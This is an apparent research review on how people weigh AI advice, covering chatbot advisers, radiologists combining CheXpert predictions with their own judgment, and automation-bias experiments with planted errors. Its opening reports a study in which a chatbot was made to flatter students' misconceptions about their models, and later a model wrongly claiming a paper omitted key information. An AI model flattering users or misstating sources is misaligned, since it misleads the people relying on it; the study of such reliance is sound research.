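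These students could easily check the advice by measuring their model's performance after each change. This helped a little, since they rated their models as less improved after using the flattering chatbot. But they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 (71%) did not notice the flattery. A performance score can show that a model is still bad without showing that the adviser is the reason, and some students attributed the difference to how they had asked their questions.

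Misconceptions also led to under-reliance, as in Dunning's compound-interest problem. The candid chatbot correctly told one student that a model was overfitting, meaning it had matched its training data too closely to do well on new cases. The student was convinced that this could not be the problem, ignored the suggested fix and rated the chatbot low on reliability.

The gap probably overstates the danger of ordinary chatbots. Bo and colleagues made one chatbot flatter on purpose, and both chatbots drew on a system that had seen the list of planted errors, so the candid one may have been unusually good at correcting misconceptions. Students also had to write down their theories before they started, which gave the flattering chatbot more to agree with. The study had no expert group for comparison. Students who knew more about machine learning were no more likely to notice the flattery, although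 their knowledge varied little.

### Knowing which answers to check

Poor checking would matter less if people could tell in advance which answers were likely to be wrong. They could then use AI where it is dependable and ask an expert about the rest.

A 2023 experiment suggested that AI errors are hard to spot. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) recounts how Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave AI to consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks within the AI's abilities, the consultants worked faster and better. On a task the AI could not solve correctly, those who used it did about 19 percentage points worse than those who worked without it. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier", because users often can't tell which side of it a task is on.

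Brookings attributes the result to consultants lacking the domain expertise to detect the AI's errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because similar consultants did better on the same task without AI. Presumably, some of the consultants the AI misled would have found the right answer on their own, so they had at least some of the relevant knowledge but didn't use it, or didn't trust it over a confident answer.

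AI errors are still hard to predict, although AI has improved so much since 2023 that a task from that time doesn't show what it gets wrong now. The agent that Ma and colleagues used could write working code for an entire analysis, but it made a basic mistake in the reasoning behind the analysis. A user who saw how well it programmed might easily have trusted its reasoning too.

How hard a question looks is not a reliable guide either. Some of the questions Martin-Boyle and colleagues collected simply asked how a study was carried out, but the model often left out steps or failed to combine steps that the paper described in different places. There were only nine such questions, though, and newer models may well do better on them.

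Non-experts would be misled less often if an AI declined the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first gives wrong answers to 24 of the others and declines 16, so more than a quarter of its answers are wrong. The second gives only two wrong answers and declines 38, so about 3% of its answers are wrong. A user of the second model could reasonably take the fact that it answered as a sign that the answer is right. Someone who got used to doing this and then switched to the first model would often be misled, and might not be able to tell from the wording of the answers.

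An AI's admission of ignorance can also be wrong. The model that the NASA scientists examined responded that it could not read figures, which one of them called "a very virtuous response". But when asked what type of microphone architecture a paper had developed, it answered that the text did not explicitly state this, even though the paper's whole purpose was to explain that architecture. Anyone could have found the mistake by opening the paper, but a reader who believed the answer would have had no reason to check.

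## Weighing AI advice against one's own judgment: radiologists

Someone who can spot many of an AI's errors still has to decide how far its advice should change their mind. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are a good test because they have the knowledge that workers lack, according to the verification objection. If even they do poorly at combining AI advice with their own opinions, domain knowledge is not enough to act well on advice, though this would not show that people with less knowledge do worse.

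### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad conditions: airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, and cardiomediastinal abnormality, which affects the heart or the space around it.

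Participants always saw the X-ray. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can settle questions that the X-ray leaves open. For example, a cloudy patch is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but without a cough it is more likely to be blood, which can be a sign of cancer.

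The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier introduced in 2019. It was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. Participants knew this. Before they started, they read about the AI's accuracy and looked at its predictions for 50 example patients. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought it was inaccurate.

The experiment had three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 X-rays, 15 with each combination of information, and never saw the same patient twice. This allows a clean comparison of averages but can't show how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of a particular patient. So in the second, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 X-rays four times each, once with each combination, and waited at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Some might still remember them, so in the third, 35 radiologists read 50 X-rays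 first without the AI and then with it.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers had five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, assess all 324 patients using the X-ray and the history. A condition counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that standard.

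By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When participants saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18.3% closer to the AI's. But their estimates were on average about 23 percentage points from the standard with or without the AI, and participants took about 4% longer with it. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4.0%.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The participants were as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The participants also had useful information to combine. The researchers calculated that an ideal combination of the participants' estimates and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of participants.

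The AI's measured performance depends on who sets the standard. When the researchers replaced the five specialists with the average assessment of the other participants, the AI beat 43% of participants instead of 78%. That standard favors the participants because it repeats any mistake most of them make, but the five specialists could also share mistakes. The finding of no average benefit is more robust. Across six other ways of scoring the answers, the effect of showing the AI's predictions without the history ranged from an improvement of 0.6 percentage points to a deterioration of 1.9.

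### Where the AI helped and where it did harm

Although the average effect was flat, the AI's predictions had large effects in both directions. Seeing a prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI gave a condition a probability close to zero, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range, meaning the prediction was uncertain.

The AI's effect varied in a similar way with the radiologists' own confidence. It helped with cases where they had been unsure without it, and did harm where they had been confident that a condition was absent. Some of the apparent harm may be due to chance. A radiologist who happens to give an unusually low estimate on one reading will tend to give a higher one on the next, with or without AI. If the patient doesn't have the condition, the higher estimate looks like harm from the AI. Sorting the cases by the AI's prediction avoids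 this problem, because the prediction is the same at every reading.

Someone who combines evidence correctly cannot expect to do worse by seeing more of it, because they can ignore useless evidence. Since uncertain AI predictions made radiologists do worse, the radiologists must have been making some kind of mistake when they weighed the AI's opinion against their own.

### An equation for changing one's mind

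Odds make such mistakes easier to describe. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the condition is present than if it is absent. If an AI flags 60% of patients who have a condition and 10% of those who don't, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 6. A doctor who thought the odds were even before seeing the flag should then put them at 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

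Agarwal and colleagues use an equation that allows people to give either source of evidence too much or too little weight:

log(final odds) = *b* · log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* · log(own odds)

"Own odds" are the odds the radiologist would give without the AI. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so without them the equation multiplies the likelihood ratio raised to the power *b* by the radiologist's own odds raised to the power *d*. Someone who weighs both sources correctly has a *b* and a *d* of 1. A person whose *b* is below their *d* gives the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion, which is automation neglect, and a person whose *b* is above their *d* gives it too much, which is automation bias.

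In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists gave their own opinions nearly full weight (*d* = 0.88) and the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were independent (*b* = 0.26). With these weights, a radiologist who started at even odds and saw a flag with a likelihood ratio of 6 would end up at 61% instead of 86%.

The size of this gap is less certain than it looks. In one check, the researchers adjusted the radiologists' stated probabilities to match how often the conditions were present by the specialists' standard, and the estimated weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologists' own opinions. These weights would mean that radiologists showed almost no automation neglect and instead gave too little weight to both sources. The weights also varied a lot from one radiologist to another.

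Automation neglect can't by itself explain why the AI did harm. Suppose a radiologist gives their own opinion its full weight and correctly understands what the AI adds, but doesn't adjust their judgment enough. They will sometimes stick to a wrong decision that the AI's advice should have led them to change. But the evidence justifies any change they do make, so on average they can only gain from the advice.

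### Counting the same evidence twice

If a radiologist and an image classifier both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, the radiologist learns little from the AI's alarm. The relevant likelihood ratio is the one among patients whose X-rays look the same to the radiologist, and it can be much lower than the ratio among patients in general. Radiologists who ignore this in effect count the same evidence twice, an error that Agarwal and colleagues call "signal dependence neglect".

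Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the odds of a condition at 1 to 4. The AI then flags the X-ray. Among patients in general, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 6. But among patients with a shadow like this one, the AI flags 96% of those who have the condition and 80% of those who don't. The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the likelihood ratio she should use is only 1.2.

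| How the radiologist uses the flag | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1/4 × 1.2 = 0.30 | 23% |
| Ignoring the overlap, with full weight on the AI | 1/4 × 6 = 1.50 | 60% |
| Ignoring the overlap, with half weight on the AI | 1/4 × √6 ≈ 0.61 | 38% |
| Ignoring the overlap, with the estimated weights | (1/4)^0.88 × 6^0.26 ≈ 0.47 | 32% |

The flag should barely change the radiologist's estimate. A radiologist who fully trusts the AI and ignores the overlap would triple their estimate, and giving the AI too little weight makes that error smaller. Training that persuaded radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the overlap, would therefore make this estimate worse.

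In other cases it would improve the estimate. If the AI had reacted to something the radiologist had overlooked, the likelihood ratio might really be 6. The correct estimate would then be 60%, and a radiologist with the estimated weights would again say 32%, which is far too low. Because the same response is too strong for one patient and too weak for another, it isn't good general advice to tell radiologists to trust the AI more or to trust it less.

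Overlap can even reverse what a prediction means. Suppose a shadow is so distinct that the AI would almost certainly give a high probability if the condition were present, yet it gives 40%. That might be concerning for a typical patient, but a radiologist who has seen the shadow should take it as a reason to doubt that the condition is present. This may be why uncertain predictions did harm. In 22.5% of assessments, the AI's prediction pointed one way when taken alone and the other way given the radiologist's own estimate.

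The effects of assistance were consistent with this reasoning. In about a quarter of assessments, the AI's evidence supported the conclusion it appeared to support and was at least as strong as it appeared, and seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 9.5 percentage points. In just over half, the evidence supported the apparent conclusion but was weaker than it appeared, and error rose by 3.2 points. In the remaining 22.5%, it supported the opposite conclusion, and error rose by 4.2 points. Weighted by frequency, these effects nearly cancel out. However, assessments were sorted into these groups partly using the radiologists' unassisted estimates, so chance variation between readings could account for some of the differences.

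The researchers also compared three versions of the equation. The one in which radiologists ignore overlap fitted the data much better than the two that allow for it, and was the only one that reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions.

A simpler explanation for some of that harm may be that the AI's percentages appear to have been too high. They averaged about 31% in the first design, while the two main conditions were present in only about 15% of cases by the specialists' standard. A radiologist who accepted a prediction of 40% as accurate could have been misled without counting anything twice. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood what the AI's predictions meant.

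### Why the researchers rarely pair radiologists with the AI

If radiologists misuse the AI's predictions, it may be better not to show them the predictions. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction: a radiologist alone, the AI alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and that the prediction is free. They treated a missed condition as about twice as bad as a false alarm, based on participants' treatment recommendations. These calculations use the experiment's results directly, so they don't depend on the updating equation being right.

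When the AI is confident that a condition is absent, seeing its prediction makes radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone is more accurate still, so adding a radiologist raises the cost and lowers accuracy. When the AI is unsure, radiologists do better than the AI, and they do best without seeing its prediction. A radiologist working with the AI is therefore the best choice in few cases.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to about 51%, mostly without the AI. Even when the aim is only to minimize errors, dividing the cases this way saves about half of the radiologists' time. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own evidence, far more cases would go to a radiologist working with the AI. The result depends on how these radiologists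 used these predictions, and training might change it.

To set a rule for when radiologists should defer to an AI, a hospital needs to know how often each is right when the other is wrong. Their separate accuracy rates don't show this, so the hospital needs data on both judging the same cases. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that even if a person's and an AI's stated probabilities are both reliable, that isn't enough to determine when to defer to which.

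With better AI, more cases would go to the AI alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model of people who ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own. In the model, a sufficiently capable AI outperforms any person who uses its advice, unless people get better at using it. CheXpert was already several years old when Agarwal and colleagues published their results, so the share of cases it could safely handle alone is a poor guide to what current systems could do.

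Radiologists may also treat AI differently in their daily work than in an experiment with old cases. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have become used to accepting its answers.

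### Which radiologists gained

About 48% of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment became more accurate on average with the AI. If hospitals could predict which radiologists would improve, they could give the AI only to them.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tried to predict who would benefit from AI assistance, using 140 of the participants and 15 diagnostic tasks. Participants varied widely in experience, from 1 to 45 years, and about half had used AI tools before, according to Rajpurkar's *Reporting Summary* (2024). But neither years of experience, nor specializing in chest radiology, nor familiarity with AI predicted who would benefit.

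Skill didn't predict how much radiologists gained from AI help either. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between low skill and large gains when they used the same unassisted readings to measure both, but no significant link when they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. The first method is misleading because some radiologists do badly on a set of cases partly through bad luck, and they tend to do better the next time with or without help. Their bad luck makes them look less skilled than they are and makes the AI look more helpful than it is. Radiologists who were more accurate without the AI generally remained more accurate with it.

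The quality of the AI's prediction mattered more. When the AI's probability was within 20 percentage points of the standard, it reduced radiologists' error by an average of 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was very rare, their error rose by about 17 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that radiologists struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. They also caution that the cases the AI gets badly wrong may differ in other ways. Researchers can reduce this problem by deliberately giving radiologists wrong AI readings.

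Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data for all 227 radiologists and reached a somewhat different conclusion. Martin counted each estimate as a yes or a no across all 15 tasks and found that average accuracy rose slightly with the AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Martin also looked at skill together with calibration, which is how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. Radiologists gained more if they were less accurate than others with the same calibration, or better calibrated than others with the same accuracy.

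An earlier experiment by Andrew Caplin, Martin and others found the same pattern in online participants who judged people's ages from photographs. If the pattern holds more widely, a worker with modest skills and a realistic view of them could be well placed to benefit from AI. But the evidence from radiologists is fairly weak. For a typical gap between radiologists, each difference is around half a percentage point, and neither is statistically significant in a group of 140 meant to match the one Yu and colleagues studied.

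### From radiologists to non-experts

Even if specialists misweigh AI advice, novices won't necessarily do worse. Novices know less about what an X-ray can and can't show, so they have a harder time working out what the AI has already taken into account, and their own estimates are less accurate. But they also have less information of their own, so there is less they could count twice, once in their own estimate and once in the AI's advice.

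In Amin and colleagues' model, how much this matters depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person already knows. With no overlap, a person who never thinks about where the AI's advice comes from loses nothing by that and still gains from the advice. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. With high overlap, giving the person the AI's advice is never the best option, and either the person or the AI should decide alone, depending on how good the AI is.

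In this model, a worker benefits from having information that the AI lacks. For example, a nurse who can't read X-rays might notice that a patient has a fever and a cough, and put the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 4. An AI that has seen only the X-ray then flags it, with a likelihood ratio of 6. If a fever and cough don't change the chance of a flag, either among patients with pneumonia or among those without it, the nurse can multiply 1/4 by 6 to get odds of 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. This is the correct answer for the nurse, although the same calculation was a serious mistake for the radiologist in the earlier example.

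If the nurse gave the AI as little weight as the radiologists did, the result would be 32%. The nurse would lose much of the benefit but still move in the right direction. The main risk here is relying on the AI too little, so advising the nurse to trust it more would be sound.

This favorable result depends on the nurse starting with a reasonable estimate. Suppose the fever and cough justify a probability of only 20%, but an inexperienced worker puts it at 50%. An AI result with a likelihood ratio of 2 should bring the probability to 33%. The worker instead goes from 50% to 67%, moving further from the right answer even though the AI's evidence was sound and the worker weighted it correctly. A worker therefore needs enough domain knowledge to estimate roughly what probability their own observations justify, even if they know nothing about reading X-rays.

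It also depends on keeping the two sources of information separate, which is easy with a classifier that is given only images. Workers who describe a case to a chatbot create overlap between them. The nurse would probably type in the fever and the cough and ask what they might mean. The answer would already reflect both symptoms, so a nurse who then adjusted it for the fever would be counting the fever twice. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this, and they say it is an open question whether their conclusions apply to generative AI.

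Laypeople may also change their minds differently from radiologists. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 US residents saw photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's answer on whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimates. On average, they moved 7 percentage points toward the AI's answer. They moved the most when it contradicted a view they were very confident in, and hardly at all when it agreed with one.

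The updating equation instead predicts that a likelihood ratio of 6 takes a person from 50% to 86%, but a person who starts at 2% only to 11%. Kovach and colleagues found that two other models described the participants' behavior better, including one in which people move only part of the way to the nearest belief consistent with the AI's answer. The estimated weights for radiologists may therefore be of little use for predicting how a layperson would respond. Part of the reason could be that the radiologists saw probabilities, while the laypeople saw only which answer was more likely.

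People who give way when an AI contradicts a confident opinion will correct some of their worst mistakes but also abandon some of their best judgments. The pattern appeared whether the AI was right or wrong, and whether or not the researchers had told participants how accurate it was. However, most adults have a lot of practice guessing ages, so these participants were not novices as a layperson reading an X-ray would be.

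Comparisons between junior and senior doctors come closer to the question, but their results are mixed. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists included the right diagnosis among their top three in 78.3% of cases with an AI assistant and 75.4% without it. The difference could be due to chance, and less experienced radiologists gained the most. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of studies on three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists.

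Another meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, found that junior clinicians with AI performed worse than senior ones with AI, after adjusting for the type of scan. This doesn't show that the juniors were worse at weighing the advice, because they presumably started from a lower level and could have gained as much as the seniors, or more, without catching up. Even the juniors in these studies were clinicians, with far more training than a nurse's aide or a patient.

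The division of cases that Agarwal and colleagues recommend would also have to change for non-experts. They would give the cases the AI is unsure about to a person who works without it, which makes sense only because that person is a radiologist. A clinic staffed by nurses would have to refer those cases to a specialist elsewhere, and the nurses would mostly follow the AI on the rest.

Non-experts could still contribute by reporting what the AI has not seen. For example, a nurse who knows that a patient has had part of a lung removed, and that the AI has only the X-ray, has good reason to question an alarming prediction even without being able to interpret the image. Non-experts could also catch the AI's obvious errors, which *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* suggests as one way for a person and an AI to work together successfully.

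## Automation bias: how people stop checking

Automation bias includes giving a system's output too much weight and failing to look beyond it. Even an obvious error goes unnoticed if nobody looks for it. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the crew's work by the 1990s.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick distinguished two errors that automation bias can cause. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt from the system, either without checking it or despite contradictory information. An omission error is missing something because the system didn't flag it. Suppose an AI summary of a patient's record lists an allergy the patient doesn't have. A nurse who withholds a drug because of it makes a commission error. If the summary leaves out a real allergy and the nurse gives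 the drug without opening the record, the nurse makes an omission error.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and they had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told participants that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and the map were always right.

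Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none. A lack of domain knowledge did not cause these errors, since a glance at the right gauge would have prevented them.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right, but lost about two where it gave no recommendation and four where its recommendation was wrong. Someone who did only what the aid recommended would have scored 88, so the students' own monitoring added less than one correct response.

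### Why people stop looking

Workload is one cause. In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey trace both errors largely to attention. When people have other tasks to do by hand, their attention drifts from the part of the job a machine seems to be handling. This only partly fits the flight experiment. The joystick did need constant attention, but if students with the aid had stopped watching the gauges to concentrate on steering, they should have steered better than those without the aid. The two groups' steering did not differ significantly, and they found the session equally difficult.

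Checking takes effort even when there is nothing else to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people who labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a more favorable attitude to AI. The effect of time pressure is less certain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found automation bias in about 7% of cases, and no more often when participants were short of time. With so few cases, though, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on frequency. Participants did seem to move closer to the AI's wrong answers when they were short of time.

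People may also feel that the system has taken over responsibility for noticing problems. In the flight experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events (correlation 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). They reported this after the flights, so some may have been explaining away mistakes they knew they had made.

When Skitka tested another 144 students, those who flew in pairs made as many errors as those who flew alone. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, though the co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve. Two people may be no more watchful than one if each expects the machine or the other person to notice a problem.

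A history of reliable output also weakens checking. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalyzed an experiment in which people chose chess moves with an AI adviser. For one group, the AI was right in 80% of the first 20 rounds but only 20% of the last ten. Just before the change, these participants made good moves 70% of the time. That fell to 21% in the five rounds after it, close to the AI's own rate, and rose to 33% in the last five. The moves they picked before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop.

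People can stop checking a system without believing it is nearly perfect. The students in the first flight experiment thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions.

### Experiments that plant wrong advice

Researchers often study how people handle bad advice by deliberately giving them some. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

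| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested its staff only on those mammograms would have seen hardly any benefit from experience. Experience mattered much more when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of those mammograms.

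*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high for a product a hospital would buy. The table compares different mammograms, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 misleading ones without any suggestion.

Qazi and colleagues ran a similar test with a chatbot in a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's real recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with errors the researchers had planted in three of the cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the real recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones,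 a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

That average includes three cases in which the second group also got sound advice. If the planted errors did no harm in those cases, the loss on the three with flawed advice was about 28 points. Using the chatbot was optional, and all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians who got flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

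Liu's reanalysis includes one experiment with laypeople who judged art and another with dermatology professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience. Both groups made 24 judgments, first alone and then with an AI's advice, which was wrong five times. On those five, the laypeople's accuracy fell from 51% to 34% once they saw the advice, and the professionals' fell from 51% to 44%.

The professionals lost less, apparently because they were less willing to change their minds, not because they were better at recognizing bad advice. Their switch rate was 10% when the AI could have corrected them and 15% when it was misleading them. The laypeople's rates were 31% and 33%. Neither group appears to have told right advice from wrong. These are averages across people who each saw only five pieces of wrong advice, so the small differences within each group mean little. The groups' tasks also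 differed, so the professionals' experience may not explain the whole difference between the groups.

Real AI errors can mislead people too. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels that can burst, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without a commercial AI product, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the AI had wrongly flagged a spot as an aneurysm. Without the AI, the three least experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the spot was not an aneurysm. With the AI, they were certain in only seven. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 readings both with and without the AI.

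Three people per group is too few to say how much experience a reader needs. The researchers had also encouraged trust by showing readers five correct findings beforehand, and had told them to look at the AI's marks before the scan. But the inexperienced readers also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and 100% with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false alarms, compared with nine without the AI's marks. Because aneurysms are so dangerous, many patients would accept more unnecessary follow-up scans if fewer aneurysms were missed.

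Some of what looks like automation bias may be self-protection. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a related problem among radiology residents who saw misleading AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they classified the image correctly, they still changed their recommendation for the patient to match the AI's estimate.

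### Better AI and weaker checks

People often miss things they rarely encounter. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for targets in images that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. As AI improves, its errors become rarer, so people checking its advice may miss a larger share of them.

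People may also try less hard when the AI is good. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick candidates for a software job. They had to judge applicants on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international skills survey that had measured this ability, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters had no AI, and others had one they knew to be perfect, good or less good. Recruiters with the less good AI spent more time on each application than those with the good one, were less likely to simply accept its recommendation, and were more accurate.

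The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's tables that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse system and 74.4% with the better one. Alone, the two systems were right 75% and 85% of the time. Recruiters who accepted every recommendation from the better system would have matched its 85%, but they overruled it often enough to lose more than ten points. They may have overruled it carelessly, but blind obedience can't explain the loss. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, and is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

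Dell'Acqua also offers a mathematical model of how a better AI could lead to worse decisions by reducing people's effort. In the model, a recruiter can accept the AI's recommendation or spend effort checking it, and a check always reveals the right answer. Suppose checking is worth the effort only if the chance of an error is above 10%. If the AI has a 12% chance of being wrong about each candidate, the recruiter checks every one and makes no mistakes. If that chance falls to 8%, the recruiter checks nobody and gets 8% of the decisions wrong. If it falls to 1%, only 1% are wrong. A small improvement in the AI can thus increase mistakes because people stop checking, though further improvement reduces them again.

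If users' checking weakens gradually as an AI improves, the better AI can easily leave fewer errors uncaught. Suppose an AI makes errors in 10% of 1,000 cases and its user catches 60% of the errors. Of the 100 errors, 40 go uncaught. A better AI makes errors in 2% of cases, but the user has grown less watchful and catches only 20% of them. Of the 20 errors, 16 go uncaught, less than half as many as before. Even if the user stopped checking altogether, only 20 would go uncaught.

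Total harm also falls unless each remaining error does at least 2.5 times as much damage as before. This could happen if developers fix the blatant errors first and leave the plausible ones, which people act on with more confidence. Harm could also rise if people trusted the better AI with many more cases, or with more dangerous ones. With 2,500 cases instead of 1,000, 40 errors would get through again, although some of the extra cases might otherwise have received no attention.

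Checking helps much less with the better AI, because the user catches only four errors in every 1,000 cases, down from 60. If the user also replaces five of the AI's 980 right answers with wrong ones, checking lowers accuracy. An organization that employs someone mainly to catch errors is then getting little for the salary, and could easily overestimate how much protection that person provides.

### Too much weight and too little

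These results seem to conflict with those of Agarwal and colleagues, whose radiologists gave the AI too little weight by most estimates. Part of the conflict arises because experiments on automation bias concentrate on cases where the AI is wrong, which can reveal over-reliance but not under-reliance. The laypeople in Liu's analysis switched about a third of the time whether the AI was right or wrong, so they would seem too trusting in a study of only wrong advice and too skeptical in a study of only right advice.

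The format of the advice probably also matters. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw a single definite category, after ten correct ones in a row. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists saw a probability, which makes it easier to adjust only partway toward the AI's answer. People may also be less likely to change an answer they have already given. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then reviewed an AI's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They detected 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. But they changed their own ratings only 17% of the time when the AI was right and 21% of the time when it was wrong. Answering first can't be the whole explanation, because most of Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists saw the AI's prediction alongside the X-ray.

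Confident people tend to resist advice, and may resist it more over time. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports an experiment on financial decisions in which participants who considered themselves experts accepted fewer of the AI's sound recommendations as the experiment went on. The researchers attribute this to the burden of repeatedly comparing the AI's opinion with their own. They also cite a study of hospital radiologists, in which those in two of three departments found this so tiring that they stopped using the AI's output.

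Fatigue can therefore lead to either mistake. Someone who can do the job unaided saves effort by ignoring the AI, whereas someone who can't saves effort by following it. If this is right, a busy specialist will tend to ignore the same tool that a busy nurse's aide will tend to follow, so evidence that specialists ignore AI gives little assurance that aides won't rely on it too much. No experiment described here tests the idea directly.

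Planted errors can also make automation bias look worse than it is. A real system is more likely to fail on hard cases, which people often get wrong on their own, so its bad advice often does little extra damage. A planted error can be in a case the person would have got right. Planted errors are also usually frequent, because a short experiment needs enough of them to analyze.

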